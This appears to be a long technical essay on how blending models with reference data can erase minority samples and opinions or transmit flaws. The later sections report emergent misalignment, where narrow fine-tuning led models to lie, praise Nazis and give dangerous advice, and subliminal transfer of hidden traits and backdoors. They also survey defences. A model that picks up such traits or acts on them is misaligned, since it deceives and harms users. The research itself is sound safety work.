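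*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) is an early study of goals in a small network trained to solve mazes. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues found 11 channels in the network that tracked the location of a piece of cheese, and they could redirect the network by changing a single activation. This shows that a goal can be edited from inside, at least in a simple system, but the edit redirected the network rather than interpolating between goals. Interpolating between two destinations in a maze may not produce a usable goal, because the midpoint may be inside a wall. The network also had several goals, which depended on the context and were spread redundantly across its activations, so editing one representation may not remove a goal completely.

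Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, came closer to interpolating goals by averaging the weights of models trained on different rewards. One model might learn to write complete summaries and another accurate ones. They hypothesized that a mixture scores at least as well on each reward as the average of the two models' scores. If one model scores 8 for completeness and 4 for accuracy, and the other scores 4 and 8, an equal mixture should score at least 6 on both. This held for summaries, image captions and simulated walking, among other tasks. In two tests on summaries, mixing gave a range of trade-offs about as good as training a separate model for every balance of rewards.

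The method depends on both models starting from the same pretrained network, which keeps their weights close together. Averaging fails for networks trained from scratch. The experiments measured how well the outputs scored, but a model trained on a reward need not have that reward as its goal. Two models could both write accurate summaries while one was accurate only because it expected someone to check, and the scores would not show which motive the averaged model had.

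Shared control suggests a further difficulty. Yoneda and colleagues designed their copilot to preserve the pilot's goal and correct how the pilot pursues it. At a moderate blending strength, a pilot with a harmful destination would get the same help as anyone else if the recordings included similar flights. At full strength, the recordings' mix of goals replaces the pilot's goal instead of moving it partway toward a better one.

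## References that leave people or cases out

A denoiser estimates what a sample looked like before noise was added, and the more noise there is, the more the estimate depends on what is common in the references. With a copilot at full strength, a pilot will still often reach a common goal but almost never a rare one. The same applies to faces, opinions and anything else that the references cover unevenly.

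### How noise turns rare samples into common ones

Suppose 95 percent of the references lie at 0 and 5 percent at 4. A starting sample at 4 is a perfectly good member of the smaller group and needs no correction. We add noise with standard deviation s, and a perfect denoiser then returns either 0 or 4. The log-odds that it returns 4 are

$$\log\frac{0.05}{0.95}+\frac{8}{s^2}+\frac{4\epsilon}{s}$$

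where ε is the random draw of noise. The first term, about −2.94, comes from the sizes of the two groups and stays the same at every noise level. The second is the evidence that the sample itself provides, and it shrinks as the noise grows. The table gives the chance that a sample stays in its own group for the median draw, ε = 0.

| Noise s | Minority sample stays | Majority sample stays | Minority sample stays, if references are split evenly |
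|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1.5 | 64.8% | 99.8% | 97.2% |
| 2 | 28.0% | 99.3% | 88.1% |
| 3 | 11.3% | 97.9% | 70.9% |

A noise level of 2 looks harmless when tested on typical samples. For large batches, *SDEdit* advises tuning the strength on one randomly chosen picture, which here would be a majority sample 95 percent of the time.

Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, prove that a perfect denoiser of this kind makes the same number of errors in each direction, provided the samples have the same mix as the references. Those errors still affect a much larger share of a small group. At full strength, with 9,500 majority samples and 500 minority ones, 475 samples cross over each way, which is 5 percent of the majority and 95 percent of the minority.

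A program that always returns the most probable answer does worse. In an example by Jalal and colleagues, 80 percent of the pictures show dogs and 20 percent show cats, and the blur is so heavy that a cat is never more than twice as likely as a dog to produce a given blurred picture. Because dogs outnumber cats 4 to 1, the odds still favour a dog by at least 2 to 1, and the program never returns a cat.

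In *Don't Play Favorites*, Um, Lee and Ye (2023) observed the effect in a diffusion model trained on portraits of celebrities. After heavy noise, the model's prediction kept the pose and apparent gender of typical portraits but replaced the distinctive features of unusual ones with common features. They used a one-step prediction, which averages over all the clean pictures that could have produced the noisy one. Full denoising samples one of those pictures, so it will sometimes restore a rare feature.

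Geometric mixing is even stricter with answers the references lack entirely. An answer with a reference probability of zero gets zero at every λ above 0, even if it is excellent and the model gave it a probability of 99 percent. Language models rarely give an answer a probability of exactly zero, and when the reference probability is tiny but not zero, the result depends heavily on λ. Suppose a model is evenly split between two answers, and the reference gives one of them a probability of one in a million. That answer keeps a 20 percent chance at λ = 0.1 but only 0.1 percent at λ = 0.5. Under arithmetic mixing, it would keep 45 percent at λ = 0.1 and 25 percent at λ = 0.5.

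### Restored and edited faces

In the best-known case, a program turned a low-resolution picture of Barack Obama into a sharp picture of a White man. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) describes the program, which sharpens tiny, blurred faces. It searches the outputs of StyleGAN, a face generator, for a realistic face that, when shrunk, matches the blurred picture. The generator therefore supplies the reference distribution, although the method doesn't use partial noising.

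Menon and colleagues pointed to the generator, citing an analysis in which 72.6 percent of its faces were White and 10.1 percent Black. The artist Mario Klingemann blamed the search instead. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, he got more varied faces from the same picture and generator by starting the search at different random points. Menon and colleagues had also tried many starting points but saw no effect.

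Jalal and colleagues' experiment suggests that both sides were partly right, since the training data determined which group lost out and PULSE's search made the loss much worse. With a generator trained on 80 percent dogs and 20 percent cats, PULSE turned 80 percent of cats into dogs and only 2 percent of dogs into cats. When cats were the majority, it turned 98 percent of dogs into cats. Sampling at random from the plausible pictures with the same generator produced roughly equal numbers of errors on the two animals.

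In a second well-known case, in 2023, a 24-year-old MIT graduate named Rona Wang asked Playground AI, an editor that follows written instructions, to make her portrait look more "professional". The result had fairer skin, dark blonde hair and blue eyes, according to NDTV's *Asian Student Asks AI For A 'Professional' Pic For LinkedIn* (2023). One picture can't establish a pattern, but a later audit looked for one systematically.

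In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) used 84 portraits, balanced across seven racial groups, two genders and six age groups. They edited each portrait with 20 instructions, such as showing the person as a doctor, a cleaner or a wheelchair user. None of the instructions asked for a change of race, gender or skin tone. Three image-editing models with downloadable weights (FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit) produced 5,040 pictures, which two AI models rated.

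Depending on the editor, 62 to 71 percent of the edited pictures showed lighter skin than the original. The rate was 72 to 75 percent for Black and Indian people, 54 percent for East Asian people and 44 percent for White people. Since the editors also lightened many White people's skin, part of the effect may be a general tendency to brighten portraits. Brightening explains less of the change in apparent race, which affected 14 percent of pictures of Indian people and 1 percent of pictures of White people.

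Human ratings showed milder lightening than the AI models' ratings. On a scale where 3 means no change and 5 is the lightest, the human ratings for a sample of 500 pictures averaged 3.18 to 3.22 across the three editors, while the AI ratings averaged 3.46 to 3.64. The differences between racial groups remained significant in the human ratings. The audit measured the editors' outputs rather than their training data, so uneven references are a likely but unproven cause.

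### Minority opinions in language models

A language model can lose uncommon opinions in a similar way. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) traces one cause to the KL penalty used when training on a reward. At its optimum, this training multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the penalty's weight.

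Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B by 60 to 40, and the reward reflects this exactly, so that $e^r$ is 1.5 times as large for A. The starting model favours A by 80 to 20, or odds of 4. At β = 1, the trained model's odds are 4 × 1.5 = 6, which gives A 86 percent, more than either the people or the starting model give it. At β = 0.1, the odds are 4 × 1.5¹⁰, and A gets 99.6 percent. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case *preference collapse*.

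They replaced the KL penalty with a term that rewards varied answers, which in theory makes the model reproduce the 60:40 split. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, this lowered the divergence from the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57. Matching the split makes sense for questions of taste or opinion, but not for questions with a right answer.

The people who rate answers add their own bias. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared 6,874 pairs of answers with equal ratings for correctness. Raters tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the more predictable answer, the one to which an untuned model assigned a higher probability. Training on such ratings raises the starting model's probabilities to a power greater than 1. With a power of 5, a 60:40 split between two equally good answers becomes 88:12.

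*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks how much variety Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, lost through its stages of training. The study sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

| Version of Olmo 3 | Change after imitating examples | Variety left after all training |
|---|---|---|
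| Think (examples from two teacher models) | −62% | 38% |
| Instruct (examples from many sources) | −38% | 34% |
| Trained on rewards only | no such stage | 93% |

Imitating a narrow set of references caused the largest loss of variety of any single stage. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested questions of value, the Think version lost 78 percent of its variety. The Instruct version started from the narrowed Think model, and its broader examples restored some of the lost variety, but later training removed it again. Some of the loss was desirable because it came from eliminating wrong answers. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for only 38 percent of the drop on one programming test, but 83 percent on a test of following instructions.

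Researchers can compare the spread of a model's opinions directly with the spread of people's. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, tuned six models on answers to the World Values Survey from 14 countries, then had them answer as people from those countries. Tuning brought the models' answers 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100 closer to those of the people they were imitating. But it also reduced the average difference between people from different countries, which was 17.5 to 31.2 in the untuned models and below 11 in the tuned ones. In the real survey, that difference is 37.9. The tuned models also picked the most popular answer more often than people do.

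This collapse is at least partly avoidable. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tuned four small models on three large surveys, including the same one. For each question, they divided the probability that two model answers match by the probability that two human answers match. Before tuning, three of the models had median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, meaning their answers varied too little. After tuning on enough data, all four had ratios close to 1. The study that found flattening trained on only 20 respondents per country, which may explain much of the disagreement.

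Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two chances is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. A model that fits the survey data well therefore can't get the overall variety badly wrong.

However, their ratio is a poor test of whether a small minority survives. If people split 95 to 5, two randomly chosen answers match 90.5 percent of the time. A model that always gives the majority answer has a ratio of 1.10, which looks nearly perfect even though the model never gives the minority answer. A model that reverses the split, giving the minority answer 95 percent of the time, scores exactly 1.

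### What the remedies can do

In the worked example, splitting the references evenly raised a minority sample's chance of staying in its group from 28 to 88 percent at a noise level of 2. Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, tested even splitting on real faces. They trained five restoration methods twice, once on a collection of faces that was more than 80 percent White and once on a balanced one. They then restored 1,400 blurred faces, 200 from each of seven racial groups.

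The diffusion method benefited most from balanced training. The share of faces it restored with the wrong apparent race fell from 68 to 36 percent, and its errors became much more even across groups. The balanced collection was also about four times as large, which probably explains part of the improvement. Even after balanced training, no method passed a statistical test for equal treatment. The diffusion method still produced too few Black faces from pictures too blurred to show race, and PULSE now produced almost only Southeast Asian and Latino faces from them.

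Balancing also requires someone to decide what the groups are. Jalal and colleagues prove that if blurred pictures don't fully distinguish South Asian from East Asian people, no method can restore White, South Asian and East Asian people equally well and also restore Asian people as a whole as well as White people. Turning a South Asian face into an East Asian one counts as an error when the two groups are separate, but as a success when they are combined.

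Giving the denoiser each sample's group label, known as *conditioning*, stops samples from being pulled toward other groups. In the worked example, a denoiser restricted to the smaller group would return 4 at any noise level. Samples are still pulled toward what is common within their own group. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) describes tuning models for 13 demographic groups, with each group's most common answer as the target. If 55 percent of a group agree on an answer, this training pushes the model to ignore the other 45 percent. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that, among prompts naming stigmatized identities, those naming an ethnicity produced the least varied skin tones.

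Describing the individual may work better than naming the group. Seo and colleagues added a description of each person's skin tone, features and hair to the instructions for FLUX.2-dev. On a scale from 1 to 5, the score for change of race fell by 1.48 for Black people, 1.23 for Indian people and 0.06 for White people. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because these figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the audit. The drops average 0.87 across the seven groups, but the editor's average score was only 1.62 before the descriptions were added, so it could have fallen by at most 0.62.

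A user can ask a language model for several answers at once. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking for, say, five jokes with their probabilities, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as a plain request did. The probabilities may add little, since in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) this prompt did about as well as simply asking for all the answers, or slightly worse.

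Models also seem to contain more information about the spread of opinion than their ordinary answers show. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) reports that the percentages a model states for a survey question are closer to the spread of human answers than the probabilities behind its own answers are. But a vague guess can also score well on this measure when opinion is evenly divided. One model's percentages matched Mongolia among the best of 66 countries and regions, because Mongolian opinion was spread almost evenly over the options.

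Using less noise protects rare samples but also repairs flawed ones less. At a noise level of 1, the minority sample in the worked example is almost always safe, but a badly flawed sample may need a level of 2. An operator could use less noise for rare samples if there were a way to recognise them.

A program could use Um and colleagues' *minority score* to decide which samples to correct, passing any that score above some threshold to a person instead. To compute the score, the program adds noise to a sample, predicts the clean version in one step and measures how far the prediction is from the original. In the worked example, at a noise level of 2 and the median draw, the minority sample scores 2.88 and a majority sample scores 0.03. In the celebrity portraits, the high-scoring samples showed people with glasses or hats.

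A strict limit on how far a sample can be from the references would also reject many of the bad samples the method is meant to correct. A crude sketch, for example, differs from every photograph. Checking the result instead of the starting sample can miss the problem. PULSE can report "no image found" when no face fits the blurred picture. In a test on 100 faces per group, it found a match for 79.2 percent of Black faces and 83.4 percent of White ones. Most of the errors would pass this check, because a sharp picture of a White man can shrink to the same few pixels as a photograph of a Black man.

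## References that contain wrong or harmful behaviour

A gap in the references removes good behaviour, whereas a flaw in them adds bad behaviour, even to a model that had almost none. Suppose 8 percent of the reference answers are harmful and the model's own rate is 0.1 percent. An even arithmetic mix of whole answers is harmful 4.05 percent of the time, about 40 times as often as the model alone. An even geometric mix is harmful about 0.9 percent of the time, if we sort answers only into harmful and harmless ones. The blending strength λ makes a large difference:

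| λ | Harmful answers, arithmetic mix | Harmful answers, geometric mix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.89% | 0.16% |
| 0.5 | 4.05% | 0.92% |
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 1.5 | 11.95% | 45% |
| 2 | 15.90% | 88% |

Geometric mixing protects well against harmful references when the mixing weight is below 1, but very little when it is above 1. A weight above 1 extrapolates past the references, which amplifies how they differ from the model, in this case their harmful behaviour.

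Blending toward reference data helps only if the references are better than the model in the respect that matters. For safety, this means they must show harmful behaviour less often than the model does. References that improved last year's model may make this year's worse if the newer model already behaves better than they do.

Harmful references can also prevent partial noising from correcting harmful outputs. Suppose harmless references lie at 0, harmful ones lie at 4, and the starting sample is a harmful output at 4. If none of the references are harmful, a perfect denoiser moves the sample to 0 at any noise level. If 8 percent are harmful, then for the median noise draw the sample has a 99.6 percent chance of staying at 4 with noise of 1, and a 39 percent chance with noise of 2.

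These calculations treat a flaw as a fixed share of the references, but in practice how much of it gets through depends heavily on its pattern.

### Random mistakes

Suppose an expert answers questions with ten options each, picking at random 30 percent of the time and correctly otherwise. The expert then picks the right option 73 percent of the time and each wrong one 3 percent of the time. A model that reproduces these probabilities is no more accurate than the expert, but a model that always picks the most probable option is right every time. *Transcendence* (2024) proves a general version of this result for sampling at a low temperature, which favours probable answers. With several experts, the method works only if their errors are uncorrelated, as *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) points out.

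Blending alone doesn't remove the expert's mistakes. At full strength it reproduces the expert's 73 percent, so removing them also requires lowering the temperature. That would also remove minority opinions, because the probabilities don't distinguish a rare error from a rare view.

Mistakes in a prompt's examples don't average out so neatly. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave language models up to 40 labelled texts and asked them to label a new one, for example by sentiment. They corrupted the labels in three ways. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the average loss of accuracy over 14 datasets, compared with 40 correct examples, was:

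| Labels in the examples | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Consistently swapped (for example, "negative" on every positive text) | 28 points |
| Random | 15 points |
| Half correct, half swapped | 12 points |

Consistent errors did about twice as much damage as random ones. On most datasets, the damage also grew with the number of examples, which acts as a kind of blending strength here. The model was copying the errors rather than getting confused. On tasks with more than two labels, it chose the specific swapped label twice as often after 40 examples as at the start.

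The copying happens late in the network. When Halawi and colleagues switched off the layers after the sixteenth, accuracy with swapped labels rose from 37 to 48 percent, while accuracy with correct labels fell only from 65.5 to 64.0 percent.

Newer results for small models conflict. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), all the models, including some with just over a billion parameters, learned consistently flipped labels from examples. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes that small models cannot flip their labels.

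### Mistakes that the writers share

People who write references often make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from the same textbook or find the same arguments persuasive. Such errors don't cancel out, so a better model has to depart from its references to avoid them.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether this happens by fine-tuning strong models from the GPT-4 family on labels from much weaker ones. They measured how far the strong model's score rose above the weak model's, as a fraction of the rise it achieves when trained on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60 percent, and the strong model scores 75 percent when trained on the weak labels and 90 percent when trained on correct ones, it has recovered half the gap.

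On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. But in predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to alignment, students usually recovered only about 10 percent.

The pattern of the errors mattered as much as their number. Burns and colleagues found that a student trained on randomly flipped labels became much more accurate than those labels, but hardly improved on a weak model built to make errors the student could reproduce exactly. In an extreme test, they wrote the weak model's answer into every question, and the student recovered only 0.2 percent of the gap, compared with about 20 percent without this hint.

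Training length works like a blending strength. When the weak model was far behind the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the peak would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding the peak requires the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives theoretical support for this pattern and also concludes that the weak model must be reasonably accurate and well calibrated.

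Burns and colleagues had more success with a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. The term raised the median recovery from about 25 to nearly 80 percent with the weakest supervisor and the strongest student. In effect, it weakens the blending wherever the student is confident. This is useful if the student is right, but it would also preserve the student's confident errors.

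The experiments may underestimate how many errors a model would copy from references written by people. Larger students copied fewer of the weak model's errors, perhaps because those errors were hard for them to predict. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes.

Another approach avoids imitating the weaker source. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that direct imitation makes a strong student perform more like its weaker teachers. It instead applies the difference between a better and a worse weak model to the strong one, much as proxy-tuning does. Errors that both weak models make would then largely cancel, but errors that only the better one makes would remain.

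### Narrow bad examples with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers to 6,000 coding requests that contained security holes and no warnings about them. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

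In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect by training models on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than blatantly wrong advice. The effect also appeared when a grader rewarded wrong answers during training, so a model can become misaligned without harmful text to imitate.

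The team used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after training. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned. One plausible explanation is that training on bad advice makes a kind of character more likely, and that character also gives bad answers on other subjects.

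In mixed data, broad misalignment appeared only when wrong answers made up at least 25 to 75 percent of the examples, depending on the field. By that measure, a reference set with 8 percent harmful examples would seem fairly safe.

Dubiński and colleagues found that ordinary tests can miss misalignment caused by harmful training data. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with helpful chat in different proportions. On the standard questions, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time, even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code. But when they asked for answers as Python strings, a format that resembles the insecure code, the rate was 22.3 percent with only 20 percent insecure code in the data, and 25.0 percent with 90 percent. Some misalignment appeared even with 5 percent insecure code.

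A second experiment used recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers to a remark about a fishing trip were misaligned.

Diluting bad references doesn't necessarily reduce harm in proportion on every prompt. An average harm rate of 0.9 percent can mean a rate near zero on most prompts and a very high rate on a few. Training on good examples can likewise appear to remove misalignment that some prompts still trigger. Wang and colleagues found that 200 good examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. But when Dubiński and colleagues trained similar models on 10,000 helpful examples, prompts that resembled code still triggered it.

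Bad examples in a prompt can also make a model misbehave, without any training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of risky financial advice and then asked it 64 other questions. The same text appeared either as the assistant's earlier answers or as documents to consult. Misaligned answers were 30 percentage points more common when the advice appeared as earlier answers than when it appeared as documents, where the rate stayed below 1 percent. The gap was almost as large on 35 questions that had nothing to do with money, danger, medicine or crime.

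The effect depended on whether the prompt presented the advice as behaviour to continue. An instruction to carry on in the same style raised the rate with documents from 0 to 68 percent. When the prompt labelled the same questions and answers as negative examples, they had no effect. Results also varied by model, with Grok 4.1 showing a gap of 10.9 points and several other leading models showing none.

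### Traits hidden in harmless data

Some flaws can't be seen in any individual reference. In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. A program discards any output that contains anything but numbers. A student model trained on the remaining outputs often names the cat as its favourite animal. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the finding to learned capabilities and to backdoors, behaviours triggered by a particular cue.

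Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student came from the same base model. Their theory explains why, and a simplified version fits in two lines. Let the student start with the base model's weights, and let the teacher's weights differ from them by a small change Δ. On the training inputs, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how the outputs respond to each weight. One training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, where η is the step size, and

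$$\Delta\cdot\big(\eta\,J^{\top}J\Delta\big)=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\;\ge\;0$$

The student's change therefore never points away from the teacher's, whatever the inputs are about. If the two models start from different weights, their J's differ and the argument fails.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested the condition on small models that share some parts of their history but not others. For each pairing, they counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any student of an unbiased teacher did.

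| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| They are the same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

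A shared base model is therefore not strictly necessary, but the effect is much smaller without one. Part of the signal is simply how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues drew numbers at random with the same frequencies as the teacher's, these sequences still produced 40 to 92 percent of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo.

Keeping the student close to its starting point might not limit the transfer. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer depends on how freely the student can change. LoRA trains a small add-on to the weights, and its *rank* limits how complex the change can be. They reported that transfer peaked at a middle rank and vanished in full fine-tuning.

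Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, showed that the peak came from using the same learning rate for every rank. When each rank had a suitable learning rate, the most restricted students acquired the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the trait strongly.

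Penalties on large changes also increased the transfer. A stronger KL penalty toward the starting model had the same effect in a related experiment with pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Feng and colleagues suggest that restrictions favour learning a love of cats because it is a simple change that helps to predict the numbers, whereas memorising the sequences is a complicated one. A cautious training setup therefore doesn't protect against this kind of flaw, and may make it worse.

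For blending, this matters most when a model generates the reference data, as is now common. Using a generator from another model family should help a lot with data such as numbers, but it helps less with ordinary text, where a preference can leave subtle traces that survive filtering and transfer between model families, as Feng and colleagues note.

Mixing next-token probabilities can transfer a bias without a hidden channel, because the mix directly includes the biased model's probabilities. On ordinary text, Tang and colleagues' teacher had words related to the animal it was biased toward among its ten most likely tokens over a hundred times as often as the untuned model did.

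### What the remedies can detect

*Filtering* works best on flaws that a person or program can recognise in a single example, such as an insult or a wrong sum. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the labels the weak model was most confident about. This helped when about 60 percent of the labels were correct, but not when 70 to 80 percent were. Reviewers will also tend to miss errors they share with the writers. The plausibility that makes subtly wrong advice persuasive also makes it hard to filter. Content filters can't detect a subliminal trait, since the number sequences that carried it had already passed one.

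A filter can instead judge each example by its effect on the model. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that some harmful examples cause more misalignment than others, and that estimating each example's influence can identify the worst ones. This could catch examples that look innocent, but it first requires a test that reveals the misalignment.

Comparing several independent references can expose a flaw nobody has thought to look for. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defense via Consensus* that ordinary mixing averages a flaw instead of blocking it. Suppose the base model gives a harmful answer 1 percent of the time, and training on one source raises that to 9 percent while training on another leaves it unchanged. An even arithmetic mix of the two trained models gives 5 percent, and a geometric mix gives about 3 percent. Taking the lower of the two probabilities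 for every answer, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives 1.1 percent. A stricter rule, which accepts only changes from the base model that all the sources make in the same direction, gives exactly 1 percent.

They trained one model per source, used such a rule to write new answers, and trained a new student on them. In one test, both sources taught the model to end its answers with a joke, but one also contained a hidden preference for pandas and the other for eagles. With the stricter rule, the student kept the joke in 86 percent of its answers, and its preference for the two animals rose by only 0.55 percentage points in total.

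The method also worked against bad medical advice, even when three of four teachers had learned from it, because the fourth could block it. But a single teacher can block useful behaviour just as easily. When one of four sources lacked the joke, requiring all four to agree, by taking the lowest probability any of them gave, removed it from all 128 answers. Requiring only three to agree restored it in 104. Under that looser rule, though, bad medical answers rose from 1 in 80 with one bad teacher to 36 in 80 with three.

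Consensus can therefore detect random errors and hidden traits peculiar to one source, but not mistakes that most writers make. It would also often remove the good but rare behaviour that incomplete references already put at risk. The sources must also be independent, which is hard to ensure if several suppliers generate their data with the same model.

*Steering away from bad examples* requires a direction that the examples share. Emergent misalignment has one, while random errors do not. Wang and colleagues suppressed emergent misalignment by steering against the toxic persona feature. The feature also gave an early warning: its activity rose when only 5 percent of the training data was wrong, before the model's answers showed any misalignment. As with EdiText and the repaired "evil" persona, steering can also make a model worse.

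Subliminal traits may also have a direction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that a trait transfers well only if a steering vector can induce it in the model. Subtracting the trait requires knowing what it is. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify it from the student's add-on weights alone, by looking for the words those weights make more likely.

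If all the references share a mistake, it can be caught only by checking results against a standard other than likeness to the references. Moral questions rarely have such a test, but a simulator can show whether a spacecraft has landed, and a program can check the answer to a sum. The residual copilot for robot arms worked well with crude recordings of people because its reward depended on finishing the task.

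Even a good test can miss behaviour it doesn't cover. Dubiński and colleagues' models passed their tests until the questions resembled the training data. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student sometimes picks up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own, so a test for the teacher's trait can miss it. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed a trait through ten generations of models. Without the usual instructions in the prompt, the last generation showed the trait in none of 60 answers, but a probe of its activations still detected it on all 20 prompts. It is therefore worth testing both behaviour and activations.

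If the check is a language model, it can introduce a flaw of its own. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained student models only on the students' own outputs, each scored by a judge model. The judge's hidden trait still reached the students, only through its rankings of their outputs. The researchers detected no transfer from a judge with the same preference built on another model, which is a good reason to choose a judge from a different family.
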